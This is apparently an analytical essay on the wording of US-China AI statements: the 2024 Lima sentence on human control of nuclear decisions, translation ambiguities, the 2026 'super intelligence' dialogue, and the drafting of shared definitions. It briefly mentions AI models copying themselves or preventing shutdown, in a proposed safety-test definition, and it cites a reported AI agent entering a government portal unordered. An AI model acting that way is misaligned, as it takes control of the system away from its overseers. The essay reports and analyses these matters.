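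Biden and Xi met the same month at Woodside, California. They agreed to start government talks on AI but made no statement about nuclear weapons. On May 2, 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked for such a statement. According to Fox News, he said that the United States "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", that it had made this commitment with Britain and France, and that he would welcome "a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". The Edge Malaysia adds that he thought it would be very welcome "in a P5 context", meaning among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes.

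The AI talks began in Geneva twelve days later. The Americans said afterward they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected sternly to American restrictions and pressure on China's AI sector. It also repeated that China's approach was "people-centered" and "AI for good", and called for the UN to be the main channel of AI governance. Neither government's short summary mentioned nuclear weapons, and the two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

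Relations on nuclear matters then got worse. In July China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. In September about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "blueprint" for military AI at a summit in Seoul. Its nuclear passage largely repeated the Western wording of 2022. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024) reported.

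Two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence. At a briefing after the meeting, a journalist asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan replied that only the Chinese could explain their decision. When the journalist pressed him, he said, according to the White House transcript, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

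An analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites earlier reports that Washington had been pushing a reluctant China toward such an agreement. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) also mentions months of reported resistance. Neither government has published its drafts, so outsiders can't tell who proposed the final wording or which versions the other side rejected.

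### The American and Chinese texts

Each government published its own readout of the meeting, and Biden and Xi signed no joint document. The state news agency Xinhua published the Chinese text in a report by Han and Yang. The official English version is in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

| Subject | White House | Chinese readout | China's official English |
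|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier talks | "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" | 就人工智能治理进行了坦诚和建设性对话 | The same as the American text; the Chinese has "AI governance" |
| Risks and safety | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Absent | Absent |
| Benefits | "promote AI for good for all" | 促进人工智能向善普惠 | The same as the American text |
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 | "stressed the need", then the same as the American text |
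| Military AI | To develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Absent |

The nuclear clause literally translates as "the decision to use nuclear weapons should continue to be under human control". In the Chinese text, it ends a long sentence about AI. The White House and the ministry's translators both made it a separate sentence, and the ministry's translators also added the verb "stressed".

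The Chinese clause can also be read as "uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", because 维持……的决定 can mean "uphold the decision that". This reading would make the commitment wider, since humans would control the *use* of the weapons and not only the decision to use them. The official English makes clear that the ministry meant the narrower commitment, but a treaty lawyer would want to reword the clause.

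About three and a half hours after posting the readout, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). In it, the spokesperson listed the meeting's "common understandings", including AI risks, safer AI and prudence with military AI. China therefore accepted all the points in the American text, but it left several of them out of the account that Chinese newspapers printed and put them in this supplement, which fewer people would read.

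### Reading the sentence phrase by phrase

To "affirm the need" for something is to state that it ought to happen, without promising to do it. The English wording and the Chinese 应 ("should") both fall equally short of the three Western powers' 2022 statement that they *would* maintain human control. Sullivan told reporters that the readout would state the result "as an agreement", but the American sentence does not contain the word "agreed".

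In the same readout, Xi listed Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system and its right to development as four "red lines" that nobody may challenge. He did not apply that stronger term, or "bottom line", to AI and nuclear weapons.

"Maintain" implies that humans already have control, so each government can say it complies by carrying on as before, and neither has admitted that it ever considered an alternative to human control.

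"Human control" does not specify which human, or how much that person must know and do. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on AI in the US military, points out that "human in the loop" conveys only "a degree of direct human involvement". "Control" sounds stronger but is just as vague without a definition. Suppose an AI system recommends a nuclear strike, gives the leader four minutes to answer, and shows only the evidence that supports its recommendation. If the leader approves the strike, a human has still formally made the decision.

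The narrowest part of the sentence is "the decision to use". The Western wording also covers actions that inform the decision or carry it out, and the US Nuclear Posture Review includes the decision to stop using nuclear weapons. The table compares the two wordings by their ordinary meaning because neither government has published an interpretation of the Lima sentence.

| Stage | What an AI system might do | Lima sentence | US policy of 2022 |
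|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Classify sensor signals as an incoming attack | Not covered | A human must take part |
| Advice | Rank the possible responses for the leader | Not covered | A human must take part |
| Decision | Order an attack by itself | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Targeting | Choose targets after the leader has ordered an attack | Unclear | A human must take part |
| Launch | Transmit the order and fire the missile | Not covered | A human must take part |
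| Delivery | Steer the missile around defenses | Not covered | Unclear |
| Ending an attack | Decide whether further strikes go ahead | Unclear | A human must take part |

A machine's error may well matter most in early warning. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors so. He had no authority to use nuclear weapons, and his job was to inform the people who did. A government that replaced an officer in his role with an AI system would not violate the November 2024 statement, as long as a leader still gave the final order.

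*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, has a wider scope than the statement. It covers the whole "nuclear enterprise", which includes weapons, delivery systems, the platforms that carry them, and command and control. AI might be useful in parts of this, for example to predict when equipment needs maintenance. Human control of nuclear decisions is only one of the article's five principles for using AI responsibly, because some of the risks come from the nature of machine learning.

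The nuclear sentence also doesn't mention AI. Readers know it concerns AI from the surrounding sentences. Taken alone, it would apply equally to an older automatic launch system without machine learning. In that respect it is broader than a clause about AI, and it avoids the difficulty of defining AI. But a diplomat who wants to cite it as a commitment about AI has to quote the whole paragraph.

Finally, the text has no operative clause. It does not require any reporting or allow either side to inspect the other's systems, and neither government named an office to work out the details. Verification would be very hard in any case, because nuclear powers keep their command systems secret and an inspector who examined the software could not know what an operator might install later.

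### What the headlines added

Many newspapers made the sentence stronger. Reuters' headline, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), kept the "should" and attributed the news to the White House, but it referred to control over the *weapons* rather than over the *decision* to use them. The story itself used the narrower wording.

Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) goes further, presenting a stated need as a promise. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) also does this, and puts its version in quotation marks although neither government's readout contains those words. GZERO Media's phrase "AI-powered nukes" suggests that China had renounced AI anywhere in its arsenal, but the text does not rule out an AI-guided nuclear missile.

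NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024), a National Public Radio report, said that humans and "not artificial intelligence" should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) likewise added "instead of AI" to the sentence. Both presidents almost certainly meant this, and Xinhua's version is a sign that Beijing understood the sentence the same way. But a news brief has less authority than the readout, which does not include those words.

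Later proposals tend to start from the exaggerated, popular version of the statement. A negotiator who believes that China has already ruled out AI control of nuclear weapons will see a clause on early warning as a small addition, but Chinese officials, who agreed only to the narrow text, would see it as a new demand.

### Why both governments could accept it

The simplest explanation is that agreeing to the sentence required little. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. The sentence also required less of the United States than its existing rules did. About three weeks earlier, the White House had banned its agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a presidential decision to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use, a rule that DiNapoli quotes.

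China does not appear to have published a comparable rule. But its nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and a party so insistent on commanding the army has little reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The narrow wording may also have suited the Chinese military. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's weapons land. AI would be most useful for providing that warning, which the Lima sentence does not cover.

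But China could have agreed to the sentence just as easily in May or September, when it declined to say anything similar, so ease can't fully explain why it agreed in November. Something must have changed by then.

The wording may explain why China accepted the Lima text but not the Seoul one. The Seoul text covered actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision, while the Lima text covered only the decision itself, so China may have been willing to accept a narrow commitment but not a wide one. However, Dean had already described the commitment narrowly in May, speaking only of who makes the decision, and China did not respond publicly. The Seoul text also dealt with many other aspects of military AI, any of which could have deterred China.

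The setting changed too. At Seoul, China would have been joining a document that the United States and its partners had largely shaped. At Lima, Xi hosted a meeting between equals at the hotel where he was staying. According to the ministry's overview, he met Biden "upon request". But the two leaders had also met at Woodside a year earlier without producing the statement, so the setting is not a sufficient explanation either.

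The most obvious difference between Woodside and Lima is that Lima came eleven days after Trump won the election. According to NHPR, Biden wanted to cement the gains he had made with Xi. A departing president is eager for a result and can't ask for much. For Xi, the sentence was an easy way to show the incoming administration that talks with China produce results, and he would have lost nothing if relations with Trump went badly.

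How each side classified the sentence probably helped as well. Sullivan called it a step "both on AI safety and on nuclear risk reduction". The Chinese readout includes it in a passage about AI governance, so Beijing could accept it without appearing to resume the arms control talks it had broken off in July. Drafters can learn from this that the place of a sentence in a document can decide whether a government is able to accept it.

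China still suspected the United States of trying to contain it, but this did not prevent the agreement. In Lima, Xi called containing China "unwise, unacceptable and bound to fail" and complained about American technology controls. Sullivan said that Biden had defended the controls and would advise the next administration to keep them. The two governments could set that dispute aside because agreeing to the sentence on nuclear weapons would not slow any Chinese company or reveal any Chinese secret.

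### Which side borrowed from the other

The evidence that the Americans took a phrase from Beijing is weak, so the Lima statement is a poor example of borrowed wording. "Maintain human control" had been part of the Western nuclear vocabulary since 2022, and the American sentence of 2024 looks like a shortened version of that earlier wording.

China's official formulation also differs from the Lima text. In the Global AI Governance Initiative and Xi's later speeches, AI must always be under human control, and the verb is "ensure" (确保). In the Lima text, humans control a decision, the verb is "maintain" (维持), and "always" (始终) is missing. Only 人类 ("human") and 控制 ("control") are the same. A Chinese official repeating the approved formula would not have written 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which reads more like a translation from English.

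Still, the existing formula may have made the American wording easier to accept. An official who checked the sentence against earlier Chinese texts would have found the phrase "human control" and nothing that contradicted the sentence. This explanation is plausible, though it claims less than advocates of borrowing would like. It suggests that drafters should look for phrases both governments already use, even about different things.

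The neighboring sentence, on military AI, is more likely to contain a borrowed phrase. The 2023 Initiative calls on countries, especially major ones, to be 慎重负责 ("prudent and responsible") in developing and using military AI. The White House wrote that the presidents wanted to develop such technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". "Responsible" is common in Western documents on military AI, but "prudent" is much less common, and together they match the Chinese almost exactly.

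Hardly anyone noticed this sentence, probably because it commits the two governments to so little. Neither would ever describe its own military programs as imprudent. If the Americans did borrow the sentence, they borrowed a line with no testable content, and the Chinese side then left it out of its main readout.

China's main readout kept "AI for good for all" and human control but omitted the American phrases about AI risks and AI safety. This is weak evidence that using official Chinese wording helps a phrase survive, because there were approved Chinese terms for risk and safety too, and the ministry used both words in its overview the same day. The editors may have just wanted a shorter text.

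### What the statement achieved

Sullivan's claims for the statement were more modest than those in the headlines. He called it important because the two countries had never said this together, and added that "you need to start somewhere". He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree "on basically anything in those spaces". By that standard, the presidents had succeeded just by agreeing on a sentence. He did not predict further steps. When a journalist asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not," and said the new administration would make its own decisions.

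Chinese officials gave the statement less prominence. Xinhua's English brief led with AI cooperation and mentioned nuclear weapons second. In the main readout, the clause comes after long passages on Taiwan, trade and the seven lessons Xi drew from the past four years. According to the Lowy Institute's analysis, the clause's position in the final sentence of the main body may be a sign of Chinese reluctance. That may be right, but Chinese readouts usually put joint conclusions after the leaders' remarks, so the position alone is weak evidence.

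Chinese officials have not treated Lima as the start of a retreat from military AI. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). He spoke of using it responsibly, which is consistent with the Lima text but still leaves room for extensive use of AI in the armed forces.

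Outside analysts disagreed mostly about emphasis. GZERO Media called the result a "big victory" for Biden. The Lowy Institute considered it the only notable development in an American readout that otherwise resembled the Woodside readout, and thought military officials would have to do significant work to fill in the details. The US Institute of Peace had modest expectations of a president with a few weeks left in office, and valued the meeting mainly for keeping channels of communication open.

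Specialists in nuclear risk have a more serious objection. *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI four months after Lima, found that no dedicated framework governs AI in nuclear systems. Existing initiatives concentrate on human control of nuclear decisions, and SIPRI wants governments to extend the discussion beyond this. On this view, the Lima statement repeated the point on which governments were already closest to agreement, and it could do some harm if politicians conclude that they have dealt with the subject.

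Defenders of the statement can reply that a norm has to begin with something nobody disputes. The Lima sentence also revealed more about China than about the United States, which had published its position years earlier. According to NHPR, China had never made such a statement before. Other governments can now quote the sentence if evidence ever emerges that China is automating the decision to launch, and a Chinese diplomat could not easily disown words that Xi approved.

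That is a real gain, but it depends on someone finding the evidence, and the statement offers no way to find it. The statement also meets only half of the May 2024 request, because Dean had asked Russia for the same commitment and Russia took no part in the Lima talks.

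## Same words, different meanings, and separate texts

After the Lima meeting in 2024, the US and Chinese governments published almost the same sentence, but careful readers could still disagree about what it covered. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to describe their relationship as one of "strategic stability", a phrase they define differently. In September they announced a joint AI dialogue under two different names. The names attracted more attention, but a difference in meaning is harder to fix when shared wording hides it. The most common source of such differences is a word that appears in almost every Chinese text on AI risk.

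### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. Chinese has one common word for both, 安全. Food safety is 食品安全 and cybersecurity is 网络安全, and readers infer the sense from the neighboring word. But 人工智能安全 could mean either AI safety or AI security, because "artificial intelligence" doesn't indicate which sense is meant.

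Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security". Global Times reported that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen in November, asked the two countries to guard against AI's "safety risks". Rediff, which also relied on Xinhua, printed what is apparently the same remark with "security risks". An American official might send an expert on model failures to the next meeting after reading the first version, but an expert on hackers after reading the second.

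Translating from English into Chinese can also lose information. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal more attention to crime and national security. The natural Chinese translation of both names is 人工智能安全研究所.

安全 also has a political sense. In 2014 Xi set out a "comprehensive national security concept" that treats political security (政治安全), above all the party's hold on power, as the foundation of all other kinds of security. A chatbot's answer about Taiwan can therefore be a 安全 issue.

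In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, examined how this affects promises about AI. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, had signed a pledge in December 2024 on 人工智能安全, which its English version called "AI safety and security". The pledge proposed a system for testing models during development. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought it showed "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in both countries on safeguards against catastrophic risks.

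Colville compared the pledge with standards that the CAC, China's main internet regulator, released in March 2025. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standards, so he took them as a fair guide to what the signatories understood by 安全. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. They list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions, partly written by an organization that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

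Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that the sample questions classify as "undermining national unity". The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programs and only described the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, but also promoted government-sponsored ones. When asked about democratization in Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed. Colville concluded that the Chinese approach includes some protection for users but puts the regime's political security first.

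The chatbot tests are the weaker part of Colville's evidence. They consist of a handful of answers, and few people doubt that Chinese models follow the party's line on such subjects. A company can also censor its chatbot and still worry about losing control of it. The filing system is stronger evidence because a company can't legally launch a model in China if it fails the CAC's standards, whereas the official guidance on loss of control carries no penalty. Colville thinks scientists and officials are right to discuss catastrophic risks, so he is warning about vocabulary more than arguing against talks.

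If a drafter writes only "safety testing", a Chinese company could satisfy the clause with the question bank it already maintains. Chinese rules also apply "controllable" to anything from chip supply to obedience. Both 安全 and "controllable" are only useful in an obligation if the text specifies the harm it is meant to prevent.

### "Strategic stability"

Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Xi had a new phrase for relations with the United States, 建设性战略稳定关系, or "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House used the phrase in its own fact sheet. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the Trump administration was adopting Xi's framing. Something similar had happened to Obama's officials with the phrase "new type of great power relations".

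*China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations article, compared the two governments' accounts.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeping competition manageable enough to produce trade deals | New rules of conduct and a new vocabulary for the relationship |
| Competition | Continues, with less risk of a crisis | Must stay within "proper limits" |
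| Basis | "Fairness and reciprocity" | The three US–China joint communiqués, respect for "core interests" and for each side's political system |
| Taiwan | Absent from the fact sheet | The "most important issue" between the two countries |

American arms control officials may also think of the older meaning of strategic stability in nuclear policy, a situation in which neither side would gain from striking first in a crisis or from racing to build more weapons. That meaning would suit a proposal about AI in missile warning systems, but neither government defined the term that way in May.

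The phrase changed slightly in September, when both governments wrote that the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Liu's account of the May fact sheet includes only "fairness" and "reciprocity", so Washington had apparently accepted "respect", the word Beijing uses to press its demands about core interests. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 Treasury Secretary Bessent left out "respect" and spoke of a constructive relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". He may have been using his own words, but nine days later Xi repeated the full September version to Trump. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which will be difficult if they disagree about the plan's purpose.

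This dispute could easily extend to an AI proposal. Fudan University's Wu Xinbo told Global Times after the Shenzhen meeting that Taiwan "bears directly on strategic stability". If the preamble of an AI agreement mentioned strategic stability, Chinese officials could argue that American arms sales to Taiwan undermined the agreement. A drafter who only wants to prevent accidents can write "reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings" instead of mentioning strategic stability.

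### Two names for one dialogue

By September 2026, Trump wanted a new name for artificial intelligence. "Artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake," he told reporters, according to CBS News. On September 22 he asked the UN General Assembly to adopt "super intelligence", or SI, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, and Xi arrived in Washington the next day.

The White House published a fact sheet on the visit late on September 25. A Chinese list of eight points followed about four hours later, and an official English version came out that evening. The table compares the passages on AI. The American wording is from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the official English is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the Chinese is from the list as Xinhua first issued it.

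| Element | White House | China's official English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment of" it | 同意建立 ("agree to establish") |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" | 交流人工智能相关风险和惠益 |
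| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 今年11月 ("this November") |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" | 人工智能事件的沟通渠道 (no word for "bilateral") |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Absent | Absent |

Most of the differences are small. Each government puts its own country first, as is normal in diplomacy. "Established" suggests the dialogue already exists, while 同意建立 leaves it to be set up. "By November" would have allowed a meeting in October.

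The English sentences are so similar that the two governments very probably worked from a shared English draft. Xinhua's translations support this. Three hours before the official version, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) described the "next round" of the dialogue, a "trade council" and "transit fees" on waterways. The official version uses the White House terms "next exchange", "Board of Trade" and "tolls". Whoever prepared it matched the American wording almost everywhere but kept "AI", so that choice can't have been an oversight.

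A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the new name. In the Chinese text of the answer, a spokesperson said that China attaches importance to the American position and respects the American 提法 (tifa), the word for an official formulation. The spokesperson added that all parties could discuss the matter further and "seek consensus" (寻求共识) as the technology develops. This implies that no consensus exists yet, which contradicts the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed on the term, without calling the claim false.

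The spokesperson's answer changed in translation. Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) renders it faithfully enough, but NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* reported that Beijing "valued" Washington's use of "super intelligence", which implies that China liked the name. In the Chinese, the spokesperson attaches importance to the American *position*, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a request they don't yet intend to grant.

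NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* reports that Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the name. Trump may have sincerely believed this, since a guest who doesn't object to his host's favorite term can leave that impression, but China has not confirmed it. Beijing also had practical reasons to refuse the name. Its framework, its standards and Xi's sentence about human control all use 人工智能, and a new term would have separated future texts from every approved phrase.

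"Super intelligence" is also newly ambiguous in English. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a possible future AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every field, while Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for all AI, including systems already in use. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government's broadcaster, uses "SI" for AI in general and then quotes a Democratic member of Congress who wants to "ban artificial superintelligence", by which she means the future kind. To administration officials, a proposal to "limit super intelligence" could sound like a proposal to limit all AI, including chatbots and spam filters.

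Both governments used "incident" (事件), the most important word in the passage, without defining it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Chinese officials may start from a broader category. China's 2017 emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents includes "information content security incidents" (信息内容安全事件), such as the online spread of banned information or calls to protest. If an American chatbot helped people in China organize a demonstration, Beijing could reasonably expect to use the channel, which would surprise Washington.

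### Wording that Washington will accept

The dispute over the name also shows that a proposal written in approved Chinese terms still needs wording that suits the American government. That government has no drafting system like the party's, but since 2025 it has favored some words and avoided others.

"Safety" lost favor early in Trump's second term. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Biden's readout from Lima had included a promise to "improve AI safety", but in the September 2026 passages the governments wrote about "risks and benefits" and used neither "safety" nor 安全.

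They also left out "human control", "people-centered" and "AI for good", though Xi used his approved phrases in his own remarks during the visit. This complicates the argument for borrowing official terms, because the two governments created a dialogue and an incident channel, more than any of their earlier AI texts had done, using plain words not associated with either side.

| Wording a drafter might take from Chinese texts | Difficulty in Washington | American wording from 2026 |
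|---|---|---|
| AI safety (安全) | Associated with regulation and with Biden | "Innovation and security"; testing models "before their release" |
| Global AI governance (全球人工智能治理) | The White House rejects it by name | "Dialogue"; "bilateral communication channel" |
| Human control (人类控制) | Acceptable if people control machines, but not if governments control the industry | "Human judgment firmly in command"; "controllable" |
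| Artificial intelligence (人工智能) | The president dislikes the term | "Super intelligence" or "SI" |

"Innovation and security" comes from the title of The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet for a June executive order. Trump also signed a memorandum on AI in national security that month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists among the memorandum's aims that the systems used by the armed forces and intelligence agencies should be "robust, steerable, controllable". "Controllable" is therefore an acceptable term in both Washington and Beijing, although the American memorandum uses it only to mean that operators can direct their own systems.

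"Global governance" is the hardest term to use. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a summit in India that the United States rejected it, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September he accepted the dialogue with China but warned, as Stan reports, that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This makes it hard to quote the Chinese source of the human-control phrase, which is titled the Global AI Governance Initiative. A drafter would do better to cite Xi's 2026 speech, or to use the human-control phrase without a citation.

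The word "control" also needs care. Bessent hoped that the two countries would share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", which is very close to the Chinese demand. But Trump, quoted by VOA, opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. The sentence "People must be able to stop an AI system" avoids the difficulty because it makes clear who controls what.

American official terms can also go out of use, since a president can quickly change the government's vocabulary and the next president can change it back. US law still defines "artificial intelligence", so a drafter who needs wording that will outlast this administration has a reason to keep that term somewhere in the text.

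### What ambiguity buys

Diplomats sometimes leave a word unclear on purpose. Liu calls the result of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity", which let Trump present deals at home and Xi present a doctrine. If each side had first insisted on its own definition of strategic stability, they might have had no summit text and no AI dialogue.

The strongest precedent is the opening of US-China relations. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain there is one China. The Chinese text used 认识到, which means "is aware". In the communiqué on diplomatic relations that took effect in 1979, the English verb was still "acknowledges", but the Chinese text used 承认, which usually means "recognizes". American officials told the Senate that they regarded the English text as binding. Since 1979, the two governments have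 argued over what Washington accepted, but they have also had embassies in each other's capitals.

Other unclear promises have led to disputes later. In September 2015 Xi said beside Obama at the White House that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Neither government defined militarization. When China later put anti-aircraft guns and missiles on the islands, American officials accused Xi of breaking his word. Beijing replied that these were necessary defenses and that American naval patrols were the real militarization. An explicit refusal in 2015 would probably have done less damage, because nobody could later have accused Xi of lying.

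The dispute over the name of AI is much less dangerous, because each government knows that the other uses a different term and nobody's duties depend on it. "Incident" and "safety test" are more dangerous because officials might discover the other side's meaning only after something had gone wrong. If Beijing did not report a runaway model because it regarded the matter as an internal fault, an American official who found out later would suspect concealment.

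"Strategic stability" falls in between, since experts know about the disagreement but the stakes are high. In May, The Asia Group thought it was unclear whether Washington had in effect committed to continuing its freeze on new export controls. After the November rule on remote access to chips, He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. He Weiwen didn't accuse Washington of bad faith, but someone who believed the May phrase ruled out new controls could easily do so.

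It is therefore reasonable to accept ambiguity to get talks started, if the unclear words stay in names and preambles. If an unclear word has to go into an operative clause, the governments can at least agree on a date by which they will define it. The September texts could have made the definition of "incident" the first item for the November exchange without delaying anything.

### Parallel texts, definitions and glossaries

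The September lists are parallel texts, in which each government publishes its own version and the sentences correspond. This let both leaders keep their preferred name for AI. Parallel texts are also much better than no text. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI was not in any written statement, according to VOA, and Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him first on "any military decisions" and then on "no major military operation" without a human. A drone that chose a single target by itself would breach the first version but perhaps not the second.

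With parallel texts, each government can still choose to quote only its own. The September versions differ in substance on Iran. The White House wrote that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while China wrote that Iran should honor its commitment not to develop one. A formal treaty offers protections that fact sheets lack. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, terms are presumed to have the same meaning in each of a treaty's official languages, and if they differ, interpreters look for the meaning that best reconciles the texts. The parties can also agree in advance that one language prevails.

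A single document can also record a disagreement openly. In the Shanghai Communiqué, each side stated its view of world affairs under its own name before the common passages. An AI text could do the same with "global governance" and export controls, so that neither government had to hide its position in a shared phrase.

Words that create duties are best defined in an annex. American and Soviet negotiators attached a long annex of definitions to the START treaty of 1991, because limits on missiles meant little unless both sides counted the same objects. The entries below illustrate the method, and neither government has proposed them.

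| Term | English definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test (安全测试) | A test of whether a model copies itself without human approval or prevents people from shutting it down. Reviews of political content do not count. | 检验模型是否会未经人类批准自我复制，或者阻止人员将其关闭的测试。对政治内容的审查不计入其中。 |
| Incident (事件) | An event in which an AI system enters a computer system in the other country although nobody ordered it to. | 人工智能系统在无人下令的情况下进入对方国家计算机系统的事件。 |
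| AI or SI (人工智能) | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. | 为实现人类设定的目标而作出预测、建议或者决定的机器系统。 |

The first definition lets China continue its content reviews but stops a company from presenting them as proof that people can shut a model down. The third follows the definition in American law and makes the choice of name irrelevant. The second is the most open to criticism. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal, and the second definition would cover a case like this if the portal were Chinese. But it leaves out biological weapons and accidents in financial markets, and a spy agency caught intruding could claim that nobody had ordered it. A government may prefer vague wording for that reason.

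Before anyone signs a definition, negotiators can check whether both sides read it the same way. Each delegation receives the same dozen invented cases and marks which ones the definition covers, without consulting the other. If their answers differ, the definition needs rewording.

Glossaries do part of this job before any negotiation. In 2008 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published an English–Chinese glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms. It gave interpreters and experts standard translations, but two sides can use these and still mean different things. "Deterrence" corresponds to 威慑, but Chinese strategists also use 威慑 for threats that force an opponent to act, which Americans call "compellence".

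The glossary that the five recognized nuclear powers presented in 2015 has more authority than the scientists' list because officials negotiated it. China led the work, and the five governments agreed on definitions for 227 terms. Outside specialists complained that the five had concentrated on technical and treaty terms and avoided the most disputed parts of nuclear doctrine. That is probably unavoidable, since governments find it easiest to define words they don't disagree about.

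The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and its work has included shared explanations of AI terms. These explanations can show officials where a translation misleads, but neither government appears to have adopted them. The hardest terms, such as "loss of control", also remain unsettled.

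The nuclear field has partly resolved the ambiguity of 安全, which can mean either safety or security. In Chinese, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses 核安全 for nuclear safety and 核安保 for nuclear security, where 安保 suggests guarding against intruders. An AI glossary could use 安全 and 安保 in the same way. But the Chinese government called the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 核安全峰会, using the word for safety, so a negotiator who relies on the distinction should write it into the agreement.

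## Whether agreed wording has led to action

Agreed wording has had a practical effect if a ministry, an army or a company later does something it was not already doing. "Human control" is the best phrase to check because it has the longest history between the US and Chinese governments. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in November 2024, and two years later Xi used the phrase with Trump about all AI.

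### The record since Lima

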